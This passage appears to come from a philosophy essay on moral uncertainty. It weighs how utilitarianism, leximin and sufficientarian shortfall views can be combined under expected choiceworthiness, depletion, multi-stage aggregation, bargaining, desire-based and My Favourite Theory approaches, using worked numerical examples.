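| B | 27 | −0.77 | 3 | 1.34 |
| C | 57 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.45 |
| D | 19 | −1.09 | −3 | −1.34 |

A wins while the credence in leximin is below about 0.53, C wins from there to about 0.57, and B wins above that.

C wins in the middle because of the utilitarian totals. If we used plain Borda scores for both theories, A would win below 0.5 and B above it, with all three tied at exactly 0.5. But C's total of 57 is slightly more than halfway from B's 27 to A's 82, so its utilitarian score is above the midpoint Borda would give it. If C's best-off person were at 42 instead of 45, C would never win.

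Removing D moves the two cut-offs to about 0.48 and 0.52. This change is small compared with D's effect on the normalized Atkinson scores, because a Borda score puts D only one step below A, however badly off D's worst-off person is.

The equal steps are still an added assumption, though, and the result depends on them. C is better than A for the worst-off person, while B is better than C only for the second worst off. So someone might make the step from A to C as big as the step from D to A, but the step from C to B only a hundredth as big. These scores represent leximin's ranking just as well. After normalization, A wins below a credence of about 0.45 in leximin, C wins from there to about 0.99, and B wins only above that.

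For the shortfall view with its tie-break, it isn't clear which theory needs enriching. We could give the view Borda scores, but then the step from D to C, which removes three units of shortfall, would count the same as the step from A to B, which removes one. Or we could treat its two tiers as the richer structure and enrich the other theories to match. We would then have to choose a tier for utilitarianism and find units for leximin, which are the same problems we had with using lists. Tarsney expects enrichment to need a separate ad hoc device for each unusual structure, including theories with infinite values and theories with intransitive rankings.

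### Ignoring the utilitarian magnitudes

Depletion adds no information to any theory and keeps only what all moral theories have in common. If they all rank options, we can use a voting method that needs only rankings, such as the uncovered set. If all they share is a division of options into permissible and impermissible, we are left with My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be permissible. The Borda rule doesn't count as depletion on Tarsney's classification, because it turns ranks into magnitudes.

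When utilitarianism and leximin are the only theories considered, both versions of depletion select A if utilitarianism has more credence and B if leximin does. They would do the same even if A's total were 82 million.

Tarsney thinks depletion discards information that obviously matters. Alice, for example, has a credence of 0.49 in a consequentialist theory on which only pleasure has value, 0.49 in one on which beauty does too, and 0.02 in a theory that only ranks options. The two consequentialist theories agree about the value of pleasure, so they share a unit. The first option is better by 1 if only pleasure has value, and the ordinal theory also ranks it higher. The second is better by 100 if beauty has value too. Alice should surely choose the second option, but depletion picks the first by 0.51 to 0.49.

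People who are unsure about the sufficientarian threshold can face the same problem. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.49 in the pure shortfall view with a threshold of 10, 0.49 in that view with a threshold of 40, and 0.02 in leximin. B has 1 unit less shortfall than A if the threshold is 10, and 55 units more if it is 40. Depletion still selects B, because the two shortfall views have equal credence and leximin's 0.02 breaks the tie.

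Depletion can also lead to a series of choices that is worse on every theory. Tarsney imagines three equally likely theories and three choices between two options. In each choice, two theories favour one option by 1 and the third favours the other by 10, with a different theory in the minority each time. Depletion picks the majority's option every time, which gives each theory a total of 2. Picking the minority's option every time would have given each a total of 10. Each theory's loss is measured on its own scale, so the example doesn't require comparing stakes between theories. But it assumes that each theory adds up choiceworthiness across choices, so leximin, read as a ranking, can't be one of the three.

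Enrichment doesn't automatically avoid this loss. The narrow normalization that MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer, which covers only the options on offer, also selects the option the majority favors whenever there are just two. To avoid this loss, exchange rates must stay the same from one choice to the next.

Tarsney's last objection is that nobody would treat factual uncertainty this way. Someone who ignored magnitudes would drink coffee that had a 49% chance of containing deadly poison, since drinking it would probably be the better option. Defenders of depletion therefore have to use magnitudes when averaging over facts but ignore them when averaging over theories, even when the theories are as easy to compare as Alice's.

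### Combining like with like

Multi-stage aggregation uses magnitudes where they exist, without assigning them elsewhere. Tarsney illustrates it with a case in which Carl's truck has lost its brakes and is heading for five people trapped in an alley. Betty can save them only by blowing up the truck with a bazooka. That would kill Carl, who is innocent, and destroy his cargo of priceless art.

| Theory | Credence | Destroy the truck | Do nothing |
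|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure has value | 0.3 | −30 | −100 |
| Beauty has value too | 0.3 | −230 | −100 |
| Killing an innocent threat is right | 0.25 | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Killing an innocent threat is wrong | 0.15 | Impermissible | Permissible |

Under My Favourite Option, Betty should destroy the truck, because her credence that this is the better option is 0.55, against 0.45 for doing nothing. Under multi-stage aggregation, she first uses MEC to combine the two theories that have a common scale. Weighted by credence, destroying the truck scores −78 and doing nothing scores −60, so the two theories are then treated as one theory that favours doing nothing, with a credence of 0.6. This raises the total credence for doing nothing to 0.75, against 0.25 for destroying the truck, so Betty should do nothing.

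This doesn't help someone unsure only between utilitarianism and leximin. Each theory is the only one of its kind, so there is nothing to combine at the first stage. The second stage is then a vote between two rankings, which gives the same result as depletion.

The method does make a difference when there are three theories. Suppose the credences are 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in leximin and 0.3 in the pure shortfall view. Utilitarianism and the pure shortfall view both have interval scales, so we combine them first. If a unit of shortfall counts the same as a unit of total wellbeing, A's lead over B is 0.4 × 55 − 0.3 × 1, or 21.7. A also comes first if we give the two theories equal variance. Their combined credence is 0.7, against 0.3 for leximin, so A beats leximin's choice, B.

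Now suppose the shortfall view has its tie-break. It then has two tiers, unlike utilitarianism, so perhaps we shouldn't combine those two theories first. If we treat all three theories separately, B wins by 0.6 to 0.4, because both leximin and the shortfall view rank it first.

| Theories combined first | Winner |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism and the pure shortfall view | A |
| Utilitarianism and the two-tier shortfall view, with utilitarianism in the top tier | A |
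| Utilitarianism and the two-tier shortfall view, with utilitarianism in the lower tier | B |
| Leximin and the two-tier shortfall view | B |
| None | B |

So grouping the theories differently changes the result. Adding the tie-break can change the winner from A to B, which is especially odd because the two policies have different shortfalls, and so the tie-break never applies between them.

Tarsney admits that a complicated order of aggregation would be arbitrary, and suggests a simpler "Two-Stage View" to reduce the problem. We match each theory with the rule that makes the best use of the information the theory supplies. First, we combine the theories that have the same rule. Then we combine the results using a rule that needs only the information all the theories supply. This works well for Betty, but how to apply it to theories with tiers is less clear.

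### Are lexical theories ordinal or cardinal?

Philosophers of moral uncertainty usually contrast ordinal theories, which only rank options, with cardinal ones, which also measure the differences between them. Lexical theories don't fit this division well. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) points out that someone who believes in an absolute ban on lying may still want to say that telling two lies is twice as wrong as telling one, or that a certain lie is twice as wrong as a 50% risk of lying. A ranking can't express this, and neither can infinite disvalue, because twice infinity is still infinity. A list of values can express it if the top entry measures the wrongness of lying and a lower entry measures everything else. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes lexical theories as combining ordinal and cardinal representation.

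That description fits the shortfall view with its tie-break. Its top tier measures how much worse D is than A, and its lower tier measures how much worse C is than A, but no exchange rate connects the two. Treating the view as ordinal discards both measurements, while treating it as cardinal requires either adding an exchange rate or dropping the tie-break.

Leximin is harder to classify because its tiers have no units. Its followers can say that C's advantage over A matters more than B's advantage over C, but not whether the step from D to A matters more than the step from A to B. Both steps raise the lowest level, and leximin doesn't measure by how much. So on this reading leximin ranks some differences but not others, which is more information than an ordinal theory provides and much less than an interval scale does.

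This makes the Two-Stage View hard to apply. Averaging lists is a natural rule for the two-tier shortfall view, and averaging numbers is a natural rule for utilitarianism. The two theories are grouped together only if these count as the same rule, and that can change the result in the example. No standard rule uses leximin's partial information about differences, so the practical choice is to treat leximin as a ranking and lose that information.

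### One step or several?

MacAskill and colleagues also consider a multi-step procedure. It has three steps:

1. Use MEC to combine each set of comparable interval-scale theories, and give the result their total credence.
2. Use variance normalization to combine these results with the interval-scale theories that aren't comparable with any others.
3. Use the Borda rule to combine the outcome with the ordinal theories.

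MacAskill defended a procedure like this in 2010 but gave it up because it violates Updating Consistency, which requires that becoming more confident in a theory not make the result worse by that theory's standards. The counterexample works with leximin as the ordinal theory if we leave out D and suppose that someone also has some credence in two comparable theories, X and Y.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | B | C | A |
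|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 4/9 | 4/7 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| X | 2/9 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 3/9 | 3/7 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At first, X and Y together favour A, because Y has more credence than X. Their combined credence is 5/9, so A wins. The person then rules out X and raises the other credences in proportion. Leximin now has 4/7, so B wins. Rejecting a theory on which B is best has therefore made B win.

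The problem arises because the multi-step procedure counts X's credence in favour of A, although X ranks A last. A one-step procedure uses X's own scores, which add to B's lead, so B wins both before and after the change. This is the main reason MacAskill and colleagues use normalized Borda scores. They also take it as further support for the Borda rule over Condorcet methods, which produce no scores to average and would require a multi-step procedure.

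Tarsney replies that the one-step procedure has the same fault. Suppose that X and Y are a single theory whose scores depend on an unknown fact. Most methods first determine what each theory recommends under factual uncertainty, then combine the theories. The single theory, which has a credence of 5/9, then favours A. Ruling out the fact that would make B best makes B win, as before.

MacAskill and colleagues respond by averaging over facts and theories at the same time. They admit that this overrides any theory with its own view about risk, which is a serious problem for leximin. Suppose the only options are C and a lottery between B and A. Leximin ranks B above C and C above A, so if we average Borda scores over the possible outcomes, the lottery beats C whenever B is more likely than A. A 49% risk of leaving the worst-off person at 2 instead of 3 would then be acceptable to benefit the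 second worst off. When we extended leximin to lotteries by comparing expected lowest levels, no such risk was acceptable, however small.

Averaging everything at once doesn't restore Updating Consistency either. MacAskill and colleagues keep comparable theories on their shared scale and normalize them as a group. Tarsney shows that this causes problems even when all the facts are known. Suppose the first two theories below are comparable with each other but not with the third.

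| Credence | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The enormous negative score inflates the variance of the first group. Normalization then shrinks the group's margin for option 1 over option 2 almost to zero, so option 2 wins, although 0.7 of the credence favours option 1. If the person then rejects the theory with the enormous score, option 1 wins, so rejecting a theory has again helped the option that the theory ranks highest.

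Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible method satisfies Updating Consistency, since that would require a non-statistical way to compare every theory with every other. Tarsney tentatively prefers multi-stage aggregation because its rivals therefore share its most serious known fault, and because it keeps useful magnitudes without inventing any.

This is a good defence against the consistency objection, but the one-step procedure gives a more stable result in the three-theory case. With credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the normalized scores are 0.54 for A, 0.41 for C and 0.39 for B if the shortfall view is pure. If the shortfall view includes its tie-break and we treat it as a ranking, the scores are 0.57 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.17 for C. A wins both times, whereas under multi-stage aggregation the tie-break could decide between A and B. However, the one-step procedure relies on treating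 leximin's ranks as equally spaced.

### An impossibility result

Economists have studied a similar problem in measuring wellbeing. *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales* (Weymark and Khmelnitskaya 2000) considers a society in which we can only rank wellbeing levels for some groups but can measure differences for others, and can't compare wellbeing between groups. It proves that a social ranking depends on the wellbeing of only one group if the ranking is continuous and places one option above another whenever everyone is better off under the first. *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* extends this result to other kinds of scale.

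*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) applies the result to anything with several dimensions, including choiceworthiness under moral uncertainty. If we replace the groups with utilitarianism and leximin, one theory has to settle every choice, and the other can't even break ties.

To avoid this, a method has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. One condition is that the ranking of two options depends only on how each theory scores those two. Normalized Borda scores violate this condition, which is why removing D changed the credence that B needed to win. Another condition is continuity. We could give it up by following the theory with the most credence and using the others only to break ties, but Hedden and Nebel think that dropping continuity leads to extreme priorities in most cases.

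Hedden and Nebel instead reject the condition that is supposed to make units irrelevant. A theory's scores could all double because we halved the unit or because twice as much is at stake. The condition requires the same ranking in both cases, but only a change of unit clearly shouldn't matter. Without the condition, a real increase in the utilitarian stakes could reverse an overall ranking that agreed with leximin, even if both credences stayed the same. Hedden and Nebel don't propose a specific way to combine the dimensions. Someone choosing between A and B would still have to judge how much total wellbeing must be at stake to outweigh leximin's ranking, and neither theory specifies that amount.

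## Do rivals of expected choiceworthiness avoid the problem?

Rivals of MEC are meant to avoid weighing utilitarian totals against leximin's ranking. Bargaining accounts model theories as negotiating with one another, Makins's account replaces the theories' own values with the strength of a person's desires, and My Favourite Theory uses one theory and ignores the rest. Each can stop a tiny credence in leximin from deciding everything. But their results depend, respectively, on what happens if bargaining fails, how much the person cares about the worst off, and how we count theories.

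### Bargaining over a budget

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. Bargaining accounts keep the delegates but have them make deals instead of voting.

Suppose three people are at 2, 12 and 12, and a grant can help them. Policy B spends it all on the worst-off person, raising that person to 3. Policy A spends it all on the other two, raising them to 40 each. If a share x goes to the worst-off person, the levels are 2 + x, 40 − 28x and 40 − 28x, and the total is 82 − 55x.

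With a fixed exchange rate, MEC normally recommends spending the whole grant on one side, because every pound involves the same trade-off. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) find this unattractive. They describe Jane, who can't decide whether morality requires her to give her fortune to deworming or to soup kitchens. They think she should divide it in proportion to her credences.

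On their account, each theory's delegate owns a share of the money equal to the person's credence in the theory. Delegates can spend their shares as they like, and they make a deal only if both gain. With credences of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in leximin, the leximin delegate spends a tenth of the grant on the worst-off person, and the three people end up at 2.1, 37.2 and 37.2. No deal improves on this, because any other split is worse according to one of the theories.

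So far the leximin delegate has needed only a ranking, but a ranking isn't enough once the delegates have something to trade. Suppose a second grant can't reach the worst-off person. It can raise the other two by 1 each, which leximin favours, or raise just one of them by 32, which utilitarianism favours. If the leximin delegate spends a tenth of this grant too, the total falls by 3. The leximin delegate would give up this tenth for a bigger share of the first grant, because any gain to the worst-off person outweighs all effects on the others. The utilitarian delegate would give up as much as 5.5% of the first grant to get that tenth.

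Both delegates gain from any price between 0 and 5.5%, so we need a way to choose one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash. For each possible deal, we calculate how much each theory gains compared with the disagreement point, which is what happens if the delegates don't agree. We then multiply the gains and pick the deal with the highest product. If we measure leximin's gain by the level of the worst-off person, the price is 2.7%, and that person ends up at about 2.127.

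If we treat the two grants as separate decisions, there is nothing to trade, and the worst-off person stays at 2.1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this the problem of small worlds and count it as a serious objection to bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover every plan the decision-maker can decide on now. That would usually include both grants, though probably not every grant the decision-maker will ever make.

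### Does leximin need a scale to bargain?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences differently. In their version, a theory doesn't own a share of the money. Its credence is instead an exponent in the product:

[CW₁(X) − CW₁(d)]^p₁ × [CW₂(X) − CW₂(d)]^p₂

Here d is the disagreement point, and a higher credence gives a theory's gains more weight. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the best option doesn't change. Bargaining therefore needs no exchange rate between theories, and a theory can't dominate the choice just because all its stakes are enormous. This is why Kaczmarek and colleagues say their approach dissolves the problem of fanaticism.

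But the formula still needs an interval scale for each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which they note excludes maximin, for example. They say they don't know how to drop this assumption. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider only interval-scale theories, for simplicity. As stated, then, both accounts cover the pure shortfall view, but neither covers leximin or the shortfall view with its tie-break.

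We can still test bargaining on the first grant by scoring leximin by the lowest wellbeing level, which differs between any two splits. If the disagreement point is as bad on each theory as that theory's least favourite split, the formula gives the worst-off person 10% of the grant at a credence of 0.1 in leximin. Cubing everyone's wellbeing first raises that share only to 10.5%. Under MEC, with utilitarianism in leximin's top tier, cubing reduced the credence that B needed from 0.98 to 0.74. So bargaining is much less sensitive than MEC to leximin's missing scale, though raising the levels to the hundredth power would still give the worst-off person 75% of the grant.

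The formula also treats splitting the grant as no better than a lottery with a 10% chance of B and a 90% chance of A, because both have the same expected total and expected lowest level. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this undermines much of the appeal of splitting. People who want to divide their donations usually don't think that tossing a weighted coin would do just as well.

### The leximin veto

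The disagreement point matters more than leximin's scale. There is no fact about what moral theories would do if they failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the status quo. Suppose the first grant currently pays for a programme that will continue unless the delegates agree to replace it. The table shows how much of the grant goes to the worst-off person when utilitarianism has a credence of 0.9 and the other theory has 0.1.

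| Disagreement point | Leximin | Pure shortfall view |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's least favourite split | 10% | 10% |
| Status quo of (2, 12, 12) | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Status quo of (1, 9, 9) | 0 | 0 |
| Status quo of (2.9, 9, 9) | 92% | 0 |

In the last row, the leximin delegate rejects any deal that leaves the worst-off person below 2.9, so at least 90% of the grant must go to that person. This would hold even if the credence in leximin were one in a million and each of the others stood to gain 28 million units. The shortfall delegate accepts even A, because A's total shortfall is 8 and the status quo's is 9.1. A prioritarian who adds up square roots would also accept A.

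Any theory can have a veto if the status quo suits it well enough. But no gain to anyone else can compensate leximin's delegate for a loss to the worst off, so it is unusually hard to persuade that delegate to give up its veto. The claim that bargaining eliminates fanaticism therefore fails for leximin if the status quo is the disagreement point. The claim is much more plausible if delegates own shares of the money, since a leximin delegate with a tenth of the grant can't stop the utilitarian delegate from spending the other nine tenths.

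Greaves and Cotton-Barratt claim only that bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that at least one version of MEC was better overall, but the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the question open.

### Policies that can't be divided

A choice between whole policies can't be divided into shares. For these cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery in which each delegate's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in that delegate's theory. Before the draw, the delegates can agree on what the winner will do. If the outcome still depends on chance after any deals, the person should run the lottery on one version of the account, and choose the option most likely to win it on another.

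Suppose the policies are A, B and C, and the person is equally confident in utilitarianism and leximin. Without a deal, A and B are equally likely, so the expected total is 54.5 and the expected lowest level is 2.5. C has a total of 57 and a lowest level of 3, so both delegates prefer it. This is a sensible compromise, and leximin's lack of a scale doesn't affect its delegate's choice, because C has the same lowest level as B.

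However, the leximin delegate would accept the same deal at a credence of 0.9999 in leximin. The utilitarian delegate would then have a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing A, which would put the worst-off person at 2. To remove that risk, the leximin delegate would give up B for C, even though this would leave the second-worst-off person with three units less. A tiny credence in *utilitarianism* would therefore determine whether B or C is chosen. The pure shortfall delegate would refuse this deal, since C's shortfall is larger than B's and at least as large as A's.

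The pure shortfall view has a different problem when nobody is below the threshold, because its delegate then has no use for the money and nothing to gain from a deal. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George gives most of his credence to a common-sense theory that permits him either to buy a car or to donate to a malaria charity. They say that either use of that theory's share is appropriate, and they welcome the freedom this gives him. But the pure shortfall view also permits burning the money, so someone with a credence of 0.6 in it could burn 60% of the grant, even though none of their theories favours this and utilitarianism condemns it. The tie-break would prevent this by giving the delegate a reason to raise the total.

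### Replacing choiceworthiness with desire

Makins keeps MEC's averaging but replaces choiceworthiness with desire. The expected desirability of an option X is

ED(X) = p₁ × d(X | T₁) + p₂ × d(X | T₂) + …

where d(X | T₁) is the strength of the person's desire for X on the supposition that theory T₁ is true. These desires can reflect self-interest and other concerns as well as morality. Makins argues that decision theory is about how to pursue one's ends, and that it doesn't require anyone to care about morality to any particular degree.

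This can give leximin finite stakes. Suppose someone would prefer A to B by 55 units of desire if utilitarianism were true, and B to A by 200 if leximin were true. B then has the higher expected desirability if their credence in leximin is above 55/255, or about 0.22. The 200 doesn't have to come from either theory, because it describes the person's own psychology.

Richard Bradley doubts that we can compare desires across suppositions in this way. In his view, a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, so comparisons make sense only within one standpoint. Makins replies that we easily compare conditional beliefs, for instance when we ask whether rain in London given rain in Leeds is more likely than tuberculosis given a positive test. That shows that such comparisons can be meaningful, but people may still have no definite answer about whether the number for leximin should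 be 200 or 2,000.

Someone who fully accepted leximin also probably would not have desires that fit the formula, because they would share leximin's absolute priorities and so violate continuity. If B's lead over A is 200, its lead over C must be smaller than every positive number, which on an ordinary scale means zero. Any credence in utilitarianism would then put C above B.

Makins could reply that someone can suppose leximin is true and still be willing to take small risks with the worst off, just as they can suppose a theory with intransitive rankings is true without having intransitive preferences. This is coherent, but the number then measures how much leximin would influence them, which may be less than they think it should. A person who cares little about the worst off could give leximin almost no weight, however high their credence in it. Makins accepts that we might criticize such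 a person morally, but not for being instrumentally irrational.

Makins concedes that swamping returns under strong motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements always override contrary inclinations. This may concede too much in the case of leximin, because a desire can override every other desire that someone would have if leximin were true and still be weaker than a desire they would have if utilitarianism were true. Full acceptance of leximin determines how the desires within that supposition compare with one another, but not how they compare with desires under other suppositions. In effect, the person's psychology determines the tier for utilitarianism.

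For the pure shortfall view, the person's desires have to determine only an exchange rate with utilitarianism. If their desire to remove a unit of shortfall would be ten times as strong as their desire to add a unit to the total, B beats A once their credence in the shortfall view is above about 0.85.

### My Favourite Theory

Gustafsson (2022) writes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people act on the theory they find most plausible. My Favourite Theory makes this a rule. It permits an option if and only if some theory permits it and the person has no more credence in any other theory.

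The rule suits leximin in one respect, since applying it requires knowing only which options the favourite theory permits, with no need for a scale, exchange rate or tier. Under the rule, a person with a credence of 0.51 in leximin and 0.49 in utilitarianism should choose B. If the credences are reversed, they should choose A.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as one theory. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.6 in the shortfall view, with the 0.6 divided equally among thresholds of 10, 11 and 12. If these are three theories, each has a credence of 0.2, so utilitarianism is the favourite and A is chosen. If they are one theory, that theory is the favourite and B is chosen, since B has the smallest shortfall at all three thresholds.

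Gustafsson considers a principle for counting theories, on which two theories are the same only if the person is certain never to face a choice where they differ. Versions of the shortfall view with different thresholds can easily differ, so they would count separately, which makes the problem much worse. If someone spreads a credence of 0.999 equally over 1,000 thresholds, each version has 0.000999. A credence of 0.001 in leximin would outrank them all and determine every choice. So even though My Favourite Theory ignores the stakes, it can let a theory that someone barely believes take over.

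MacAskill raised a similar objection about prioritarians who are unsure how much priority to give the worse off. Gustafsson's reply depends on what the objection is. If it is that most of the credence favours one option, it relies on My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. If it is that the versions of prioritarianism should be grouped together, it assumes a better way of counting theories, which My Favourite Theory could adopt. Gustafsson adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be justified, since arbitrariness is a fault in a theory.

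The last point seems to count the same fault twice. Someone who thinks that any exact threshold is arbitrary should already have lowered their total credence in sufficientarianism. If that credence is still 0.6, the fact that the view comes in several versions is no further reason to ignore it. Leximin has no threshold or other parameter that would split it into versions, so it would gain an advantage that has little to do with how plausible the two views are.

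Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for another reason. Suppose someone is equally confident in two theories and expects to hear an argument that will raise their credence in one to 0.6 and lower their credence in the other to 0.4. They will then choose between an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory selects the first option whichever theory the argument favours. But before they hear the argument, that plan has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1), while always taking the second option would guarantee 4.

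This objection applies to the pure shortfall view and utilitarianism, because both measure differences. It is weaker against someone choosing between leximin and utilitarianism, because it applies to leximin only if we first give leximin a scale. If 5, 4 and 1 are levels of the worst-off person, we could relabel them as 100, 2 and 1 without changing how leximin ranks outcomes that are certain. The first plan would then have the higher expected value on leximin.

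Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, propose that artificial agents rank options by the credence-weighted median of their scores instead of the average. This rule also lets a theory with more than half the credence determine the choice. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.9 and leximin has 0.1, the median is always the utilitarian score, so it doesn't matter which numbers we assign to leximin. But the rule requires scores from every theory on one shared scale, and it represents absolute duties by large finite numbers. When no theory has a majority, the result can depend on which numbers we use, and leximin doesn't supply any.

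### An impossibility result for all theories

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that the difficulty is much more general. Côté starts from assumptions about what a moral theory is, describing them as reasonable and extremely minimal, and derives that expected moral choiceworthiness is undefined and that any theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty must have pathological results.

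Côté's argument starts from what moral theories are in general, so it doesn't single out leximin or strict sufficientarianism. Giving leximin a scale, removing the shortfall view's tie-break, or switching from MEC to bargaining or My Favourite Theory wouldn't answer it. The problems specific to leximin would remain even if the argument failed. For someone who divides their credence only between utilitarianism and the pure shortfall view, Côté's result is presumably a problem only when they try to extend the averaging to everything that could count as a moral theory.
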